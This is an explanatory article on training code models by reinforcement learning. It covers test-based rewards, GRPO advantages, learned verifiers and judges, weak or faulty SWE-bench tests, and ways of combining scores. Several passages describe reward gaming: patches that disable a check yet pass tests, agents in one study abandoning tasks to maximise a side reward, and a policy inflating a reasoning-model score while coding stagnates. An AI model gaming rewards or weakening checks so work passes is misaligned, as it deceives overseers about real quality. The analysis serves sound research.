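# Code rewards that combine test execution with learned judges and rubrics

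## How does a code model learn from a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a procedure turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward actions more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 peer-reviewed studies that apply the method to software, from generating tests to repairing bugs. For language models that write code, the reward usually comes from running tests on the result. This test reward is 1 if the code passes all the tests and 0 if it does not.

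Tests are automatic and mostly repeatable, but they check only what the people who wrote them thought to check. Developers of coding models therefore add other scores, such as those from programs that inspect source code and from language models that read it. A hybrid reward combines the test reward with at least one other score. How the extra score can help or hurt depends on how training uses the test reward alone, so this section explains that first.

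### One task from start to finish

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open model with 72 billion parameters on about 7,000 tasks from real code repositories, and they print one of the tasks in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user had filed an issue (a bug report or feature request) saying that the method `get_shape()` gives the wrong size for a dataset after a call to `set_shard()`. The issue includes a snippet that builds a dataset of ten rows, drops the first row, writes the remaining nine back and calls `get_shape()` again. The method should report nine rows but still reports ten. The user guesses that the fix is "probably a simple one", and the developers' fix adds just one line to one file.

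The policy, meaning the model in training, starts with the text of the issue and a sandboxed copy of the repository from before the fix. On each turn it writes some reasoning and a single command, which may list files, search for a name, replace a range of lines or run a script. The environment executes the command and returns the output, and the whole exchange so far becomes the policy's input for the next turn. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the full record of its reasoning, commands, edits and outputs is called a trajectory. Ideally, the policy ends the rollout with the command `submit`, which hands over the accumulated code changes, called the patch.

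Golubev and colleagues illustrate a trajectory with a toy bug in a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates the file, pastes in the code, runs it and finds 4, 6, 8 and 9 in the output. It works out that the loop over possible divisors stops one short of the square root, changes that line, runs the script again and submits. This trajectory has six commands, but trajectories on real repositories can have dozens.

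Grading uses only the patch. For the DeepChem task, the evaluation program applies the patch to the repository, adds a test that the developers wrote along with their fix, and runs that test. The test repeats the user's snippet almost line for line and asserts a size of ten before the edit and nine after it. It is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the buggy code and passes on correctly repaired code. Tasks can also have pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the fix and must still pass after it, to check that the repair does not break something else. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests, so the rollout earns 1 if that one test passes.

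*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for coding tasks built from real pull requests (proposed code changes) and checked by tests. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the test files. It then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and removed every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, with a median of 51 further tests per task to check that earlier behaviour still holds.

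A SWE-bench solution counts only if the patch applies and every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that partial fixes, fixes that break something else and attempts that never yield a valid patch all count as the same failure. If this result is used as the reward, a rollout that found the right method and repaired half the bug gets the same 0 as one that never produced a well-formed command.

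### From 0 or 1 to a change in the model

A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. On an easy task a pass is what anyone would expect; on a hard one it is news. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the policy several times on the same problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout gets a group-relative advantage:

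advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts on the DeepChem task pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in the six with negative advantages less likely. Advantages of larger magnitude produce stronger updates, but GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far, commonly by a fifth, from its value in the policy that produced the rollouts.

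The exact numbers hang on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The figure of 0.433 is the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The sample version divides by seven, and the advantages shrink to about +1.62 and −0.54. With the population version, a group of eight gives:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
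| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, or only one fails, that attempt has a strong effect on the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

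Every token in a trajectory receives the same advantage. If a passing rollout spent fifteen turns in the wrong directory before it found `set_shard()`, training reinforces those fifteen turns as much as the line that fixed the bug. Golubev and colleagues list this credit assignment problem among the main open difficulties of training on a single final score. They add that a reward of 1 or 0 teaches the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", because abstaining scores no higher than submitting a wrong patch.

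When all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, found that such groups become more common during training because the policy solves a growing number of problems on every attempt. They discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. When they added this filter, the last of several cumulative changes, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. That result is for mathematics, not code, but Golubev and colleagues used the same filter for their repository tasks, with groups of ten.

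With a fixed group size, discarding is most likely to remove the tasks that the policy rarely solves, a drawback that *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes. If the policy solves a task one time in twenty, a group of ten attempts contains no success in about 60% of cases.

A second score can break these ties. Golubev and colleagues used a penalty for long trajectories. In the first stage, it started after ten turns and grew evenly to −1 at the fortieth, so a correct patch after 25 turns scored 0.5. A correct patch on the last permitted turn scored 0, the same as a wrong patch within the first ten. With this penalty, ten failures of unequal length no longer tie. The quicker ones score above the average, so training favours them. That may be useful if the slow failures are endless loops, but the example shows that a small extra term determines what the model learns when the tests give every attempt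 the same score.

Making the extra term tiny doesn't help either. Suppose all eight rollouts pass the tests, and a style score adds 0.01 to the reward for four of them. The mean is 1.005, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four rollouts had passed and four had failed.

### The scores that can join the tests

A verifier is any procedure that scores a candidate solution, whether by running it or by reading it. A test suite runs the code, and most of the scores that developers add to it come from verifiers that read the code.

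Static analysis tools, such as linters, type checkers and security scanners, inspect source code without running it. On a patch for the DeepChem bug, they could flag an undefined name or an unused import, but not that the size is still ten. A learned verifier is a model trained to predict whether code is correct. It reads the issue and the patch, and sometimes the trajectory, and returns a number such as 0.8. It is also called an execution-free verifier or a reward model in papers. Its training data usually consist of earlier attempts with known test results.

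A judge is a general language model prompted to grade the code, with no special training in grading. Without a rubric, it may give one overall score. A rubric splits that score into explicit criteria, often weighted, which the judge scores one by one. For the DeepChem patch, a rubric might give three points if the reported size is correct after any call to `set_shard()`, and one point if the patch doesn't change unrelated files.

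### Choosing a patch, or training on the score

A verifier can be used in two different ways. One is best-of-k selection, which leaves the trained policy unchanged. The policy produces k solutions to a task, the verifier scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Results from Golubev and colleagues indicate how much selection could help. On a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, their model initially solved 11% of tasks with a single attempt at each. This rose to 20% after fine-tuning on its own successful trajectories and to 39.0% after reinforcement learning. In 58.4% of tasks, at least one of ten attempts was correct. Picking one of the ten at random would leave the rate at 39.0%, while a perfect verifier would raise it to 58.4%.

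The other use is to include the verifier's score in the training reward. Training then updates the policy based on the score over thousands of rollouts, so the policy learns to produce more of any pattern the verifier overrates. A mistake in selection leads to one wrong submission but doesn't change the model, so a verifier can do well at selection and still make a poor reward.

Two measures describe how good a verifier is, and a verifier can do well on one and poorly on the other. The first, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on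 average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it.

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the rates at which patches are right. If it gives a score of 0.9 to a hundred patches and only 60 of them are right, it is miscalibrated, with a gap of 0.3 at that score. Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting patches into bins by score, taking the gap between average score and success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of patches in each bin. If another hundred patches score 0.2 and 20 of them are right, the gap there is zero and the error over all two hundred is 0.15.

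A verifier can have a perfect AUC and still be very poorly calibrated, for example if it gives every correct patch 0.99 and every incorrect patch 0.95. If it instead gives every patch 0.3 on tasks where 30% of patches are correct, it is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between patches. Best-of-k selection only needs the verifier to rank attempts at the same task correctly. Even a high AUC doesn't guarantee this when the evaluation pools many tasks, because much of the AUC can come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Calibration starts to matter when a system adds the score to a test result or compares it with a fixed threshold, because patches scored 0.9 should then be correct about 90% of the time.

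### Early mixtures, and a map of the field

Hybrid rewards for code predate agents that work through whole repositories. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derived its reward from unit tests and added a second network, called a critic. According to *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the critic predicts whether a generated program will work, and its predictions give the policy denser feedback than a single result at the end. CodeRL used the critic as a verifier both during training and when generating programs afterwards.

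Test rewards in that period often had more than two values. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) reproduces a scale from earlier work: +1 if the program passes all unit tests, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 if it does not compile. A policy that rarely passes all the tests can still learn from such a scale to write programs that compile.

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called PPOCoder. Its reward has four parts: feedback from the compiler, a score for how closely the program's syntax tree matches that of a reference solution, a similar score for how data flows through the program, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The two matching scores supply a signal even when the code fails, but they also favour programs that resemble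 the reference, even though a correct program may look different.

Another early argument for a second score is that programs that pass the same tests can differ in quality. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives two programs for the n-th Fibonacci number that both earn the full test reward. It proposes that a critic might learn to tell the better one from the worse, but describes this ability as hypothetical.

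By the end of 2025, there was enough of this work to need classifying. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 50 papers and groups their rewards by source, granularity and aggregation (how a system merges several signals into one).

They distinguish three families of reward by source. Tool-grounded rewards come from deterministic checks, including static analysis, compilation and test results, which they label "execution", and the share of the code that a set of tests reaches, which they label "coverage". Reference-based rewards compare the output with a known answer, either by similarity, as in PPOCoder's matching scores, or by how well a system ranks the right item in a search. Learned evaluators, which include learned verifiers and judges, use a trained model to score the output, and they label this signal "preference". A learned evaluator's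 scores can drift as models change, whereas a compiler's results do not.

Granularity is the size of the piece that receives a score: a token, a line or step, a whole program, or a whole trajectory. Masud and colleagues advise scoring at the finest level at which the feedback is still reliable. For most repository tasks, that level is the finished patch, because a partial repair can seldom be tested.

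The preference label covers both a model that predicts test results, whose errors anyone can count by running the tests, and a model that rates readability, for which no such check exists. The boundaries between categories are also a little arbitrary, as the survey lists CodeRL under execution alone even though CodeRL includes a critic. For issue resolution, the task family of the DeepChem example, the survey places most systems in the execution class. DeepSWE, for instance, trains on test results and uses a verifier only to select among finished attempts, while SWE-RL uses no tests and rewards similarity to the developers' patch. Across all the tasks in the survey, execution remains the most common source of reward, and preference is growing fastest.

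## What do passing tests leave unchecked?

Tests can accept a wrong patch or reject a right one. They usually don't measure readability, scope, maintainability or security. A test-based reward of 0 or 1 also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came or how good a successful one is.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, not from training sets. Repository training tasks often have the same form, so they can have the same defects. People usually check benchmarks more than they check training data, so training data may well have higher error rates.

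### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The patches came from the coding agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each repository, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed.

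To find errors that no existing test covers, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which gives a language model both the agent's patch and the developers' patch and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. Extrapolating from this sample, the researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which makes the agents' success rates about six percentage points too high. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true figure could be higher.

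One of the wrong patches is for the task sympy-22714. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and it refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also refused the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. The faulty check was this:

`if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):`

`im(a)` stands for the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, it returns a value that Python always treats as true, so the check always raises an error. The developers replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, which skips it when evaluation is off. The user's example now works and the patch passes the tests. But `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, now creates a point that SymPy should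 reject. PatchDiff generated a test for this case.

If a policy repairs the check in one attempt at this task and disables it in another, both attempts get the same advantage, so training reinforces both equally. This can happen without deliberate exploitation of the tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with weak tests by having GPT-4o write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They ran the new tests on the developers' patches and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed, and the team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. One of these tasks requires seaborn, a plotting library, to fit a curve when some values are missing. The original test covers only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch drops the missing values from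 x and y separately and raises an error if the remaining lengths differ, so it fails when only x has a gap.

Weak tasks were few but let many wrong patches through. On the 26 weak tasks in Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong, and on the 23 in Lite, 170 of 599 were (some tasks are in both subsets). Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test results. The program extracted test names from the logs with text patterns and often got them wrong when a result ran over two lines. After they corrected both problems, 345 patches lost their passing grade. The two leading agents on the Verified leaderboard, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, were then tied at 53.6%.

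### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample contains only tasks that a strong model often failed. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

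In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. The task pylint-4551, for example, is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The tests for sympy-18199 come from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one of them.

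OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew this advice in July 2026 after a second audit. In that audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers on each of the 286 tasks, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

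For some of these tasks, 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, not that they rejected correct ones. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

A task that a correct patch can pass only through luck or memory does more harm than one that no attempt can pass, which only wastes computation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If this happened in training, the attempt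 that used the recalled name would get a positive advantage, while equally good fixes that used another name would get a negative one.

A smaller check suggests that wrong rejections are rare on typical tasks. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, software maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 Verified tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible if the faulty tests are concentrated in the tasks that models keep failing. That would be bad for training, because easy tasks drop out as the policy learns to solve them every time, and the share of faulty tasks among the rest should rise unless developers filter them out.

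### Qualities outside the tests

METR's study mainly examined patches that had passed the tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed. METR asked them whether they would merge each patch, without telling them who had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

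METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68% to correct for noise in the maintainers' judgments. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests (35 points lower without it), and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

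Maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The gap therefore includes some plainly wrong patches as well as clumsy ones. The agents had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments, which made the comparison harder on them. But METR also made it more lenient by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to demand new tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

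Patches also commonly change more than they should. In 21 of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, the difference in behaviour came from a change that the developers hadn't made. These changes caused 8 of the 22 definite errors. On one Django task, the agent fixed the bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates.

A reviewer can only guess how easy code will be to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this with a framework called CodeThread in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took a repository as it was before a known fix and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving their names and parameters. An agent then rewrote the missing code. They kept its version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the later fix, so that it matched the original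 as far as the tests could show. Next, an agent tried to resolve the issue that the fix had addressed, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's code.

The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent-written code instead of human-written code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
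| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of these results are weak evidence, because each agent made only one attempt per condition and the FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by about six percentage points. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across all models and benchmarks, the two starting points led to different results in 454 cases, and the human code was the better base in 64.3% of them. However, the repositories are public, so the models may have seen the human code in training and find it easier to extend for that reason.

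Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that could explain the gap. Traditional measures of maintainability, such as the number of paths through a function, mostly did not explain it. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code validated its input and handled errors. This suggests that part of the difficulty of maintaining the code comes from untested behaviour, which causes no visible problems until someone builds on it.

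The gap between code that passes tests and good code is larger for security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, cites an earlier finding that attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs in BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends. In Kadam's own experiments with current models on SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real repositories, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Both benchmarks use tasks selected because security matters in them, so neither figure gives the rate for ordinary bug fixes.

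### One number for very different patches

In METR's data, the patches that earn a test reward of 1 include some that maintainers would merge, some with poor style and some that don't fix the issue. When every rollout on a task passes, the policy learns nothing from these differences. Failing patches also vary in quality but get the same reward. On sympy-18199, a patch that fixes the described bug but not the two undisclosed ones gets a 0, as does an empty patch.

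An expert's yes-or-no verdict is also coarse. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but when METR asked how close each one was to being mergeable, their average answer was about 90% of the way there. Similarly, the share of AI patches they would merge barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, although many attempts went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality.

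The share of tests passed would be a finer reward, but it can give an empty patch a high score. On a task with one test for the bug and 51 tests of existing behaviour (the median number in SWE-bench), an empty patch scores 51/52, or 0.98. Counting only the tests for the bug avoids this, but tasks such as the DeepChem one have only one such test, so the score is still 0 or 1.

### How far better tests can go

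Better tests can catch some of the wrong patches that pass the existing ones. The cheapest step is to run the developers' whole test suite, which caught 7.8% of the patches in the study by Wang and colleagues. Generating new tests is also affordable, as UTBoost's calls to the language model cost an average of $1.60 per task. But UTBoost works by comparing the developers' patch with other patches that pass, so it can't strengthen the tests for a task that no agent has solved. At the time, that excluded about a quarter of the tasks in Lite and a fifth of those in Verified. People also had to review the cases where the patches' results differed.

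Wang and colleagues tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 passing patches, and neither produced a test that distinguished an agent's patch from the developers' patch. PatchDiff, which takes both patches as input, produced such tests for 56 of them.

New tests can also cause more good solutions to be rejected, because a test that copies the behaviour of the developers' patch may fail a different patch that is just as good. One of the 51 undecided patches concerns matplotlib, a plotting library, which crashed when a user saved a figure object to a file. The agent's patch leaves out the figure's canvas (the object that draws it) when saving, so the restored figure has none. With the developers' patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right, so a test for the canvas would add a requirement hidden from the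 policy, the same defect that OpenAI found in its audits.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write tests from only the issue and the unrepaired code. The system uses an open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, as both test writer and repairer. The test writer works without the patch because an agent that misses a case in its patch is likely to miss it in its test too. If the test fails on the unrepaired code, as it should, the system freezes the test. The repairer then writes a patch and can revise it up to five times in response to the test's output.

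Bad tests were worse than no tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained repairer solved 61.2% of tasks without a test, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

Tao and colleagues therefore trained the test writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well its tests distinguish right patches from wrong ones. A valid test earns nothing unless it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' repair. If it does both, the system runs it on up to eight other patches already labelled right or wrong and computes its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right patches that pass and the share of wrong ones that fail. If all four right patches pass but only two of four wrong ones fail, the balanced accuracy is 0.75 and the reward is 0.2, before an adjustment for long attempts. The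 reward rises to 0.5 at a balanced accuracy of 0.8, and reaches 1 only if the test separates the patches perfectly.

After training, 62.2% of the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code, up from 22.2%. The complete system, with both roles trained, solved 72.6% of tasks. Most of the improvement came from training the repairer, which solved 68.3% without any tests. Adding the tests raised this by 4.3 points but required extra computation.

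The method still has some of the weaknesses of existing tests, because the labels on the eight patches come from the task's official tests. If CodeStory's SymPy patch were one of the eight, it would be labeled correct, and a new test would lose reward for exposing its error.

Better tests could also cover more of security, by running attacks as BaxBench does, and could measure speed. They could check for two of the maintainers' three reasons for rejecting a patch, broken functionality and damage to other code. But judging whether a function has a clear name or a fix needed forty lines requires reading the patch.

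## How can several scores be combined into one reward?

Let R be the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let s be a second score between 0 and 1, for example from a learned verifier or a judge. The simplest combined reward is the sum, R + s. A developer can also count s only when the tests pass, use it only to rank rollouts that have the same test result, or give it more weight when it agrees with the tests.

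Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed. They found few papers that explicitly reported putting the scores on a common scale first, and only isolated examples of rules that make one score depend on another.

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum is

reward = R + w × s

where the weight w sets how much the second score counts. If w is 1.5, a failing patch with s = 0.9 gets 1.35 and a passing patch with s = 0.2 gets 1.30, so the failing patch earns more. With w below 1 this cannot happen, because a failing patch gets at most w and a passing patch gets at least 1. The guarantee holds only if s stays between 0 and 1. Many reward models give scores with no fixed upper limit, and no weight is safe for those until someone rescales them.

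Even when every passing patch gets a higher reward than every failing one, training can still reinforce a failing patch, because it reinforces every rollout whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose w is 0.8 and one of eight patches passes, with s = 0.1. One failing patch has s = 0.9 and the other six have s = 0.1. The rewards are 1.08 for the passing patch, 0.72 for the failing patch with the high score, and 0.08 for each of the other six, with a mean of 0.285. The first two patches get advantages of +2.17 and +1.19, so training reinforces both. The opposite error, a passing patch with a negative advantage, can occur when most of the group passes. In a group of n rollouts with both passes and failures, a weight below 1/(n − 1) rules out both errors. For a group of eight, that limit is 1/7.

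When all the rollouts have the same test result, lowering the weight w doesn't reduce the effect of s, as with the style score in the first section. If all eight fail, four with s = 0.50 and four with s = 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether w is 1 or 0.1, because w scales both the differences and the standard deviation and so cancels out.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof of this cancellation and shows the effect it can have on small language models acting as agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Besides the reward for finishing the task, the agents got a small reward based on how well they predicted what they would observe next. In ALFWorld, three runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this extra reward all ended with success rates of 1% or less. The agents' predictions in these runs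 became almost perfect while they stopped completing tasks.

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the extra reward. Skipping the all-fail groups helped less, leaving a shortfall of 9.9 percentage points. This is a single-author preprint, and none of its tasks involve code. Its setup also made the problem worse by normalising over every step of every attempt, which could give a single step an advantage of 5 to 9. But the cancellation comes from the formula, so it applies to code rewards as well.

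A filter that discards tied groups, like the one in DAPO, has to use the test results alone. If it uses the combined reward, a group with tied test results but combined scores of 0.50 and 0.52 stays in the batch.

### Changing the normalisation

One remedy is to subtract the group mean but not divide by the standard deviation. With w = 1, the advantages in the all-fail example are then −0.01 and +0.01. These are one-fiftieth the size of the advantages in a group where four of eight rollouts pass and the test reward is used alone. A smaller weight reduces them further.

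*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this form for a hybrid reward on open-ended tasks. It notes that responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ much more in quality than responses with rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22). In its comparison, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the effect by treating each reward as the true quality plus noise. If the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the variation in their rewards is noise, and the division magnifies it. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results with a reward model's noisy scores but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.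 If this explanation is right, the division does little harm as long as R is the only reward, but a developer who adds s has reason to reconsider it.

The evidence is mixed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls just as well as with it, but failed to learn the format.

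Their own remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results:

advantage = (normalised R) + w × (normalised s)

Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding the results, to keep information that is lost when the rewards are added first. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the better rollout earns one reward and the other earns neither, the totals are 1 and 0. If the better rollout earns both, the totals are 2 and 0. Normalising the totals gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. Normalising each reward separately gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch.

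For an all-fail group, the normalised R is zero and the normalised s is still −1 or +1, but the weight now applies after the division, so with w = 0.1 the advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. This improves on the plain sum, although a gap of 0.02 between scores still counts as much as a gap of 0.9. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and code, with rewards for correctness, length and bug rate. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method is still a weighted sum in another form, so conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

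### Counting the score only after a pass

A gate removes the second score from failing rollouts:

reward = R + w × s if the tests pass, and 0 if they fail

A failing patch now gets 0 whatever score the judge gives it, so a group in which every patch fails has equal rewards and produces no update. Masud and colleagues recommend gates or filters rather than sums in which a high secondary score can make up for failed tests.

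Liu and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with weights, that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one even if the hard one has a large weight. Group normalisation helps to explain why. While the policy can't yet solve a task, R is the same for every rollout, so only differences in the easy score affect the update. In their tests, models trained with a gate did better on the priority objective than models trained with a larger weight on it. With the gate in place, smaller adjustments to the weights also had the intended effect.

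The best-known gate for code is Posterior-GRPO, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, present under a newer name. The policy first writes out its reasoning and then a program. A separate reward model, trained on better and worse versions of the same reasoning, rates the reasoning from 0 to 1, and this rating counts only if the program passes every test. The full reward also includes 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format:

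reward = format + R + R × reasoning score

A well-formatted answer with excellent reasoning (0.9) and a failing program gets 1. One with poor reasoning (0.2) and a passing program gets 2.2.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems. Its average score over several coding benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with rewards for tests and format alone, and 58.5% after training that also used the gated reasoning score. Qwen3-4B, trained with the same reward model, scored 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with 32.5% after test-only training.

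They also compared three ways of using the reasoning score over the first 500 training steps. The first added it to every reward. The second multiplied it by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed nine of ten tests kept 90% of its reasoning score. The third, the strict gate, did best on LiveCodeBench. With plain addition, which did worst, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. The weight in this test was 1, so a failing program could at best tie with a passing one, yet the policy still learned to optimize for the reward model. This fits the arithmetic above, since training can go wrong even when failing programs never outscore passing ones.

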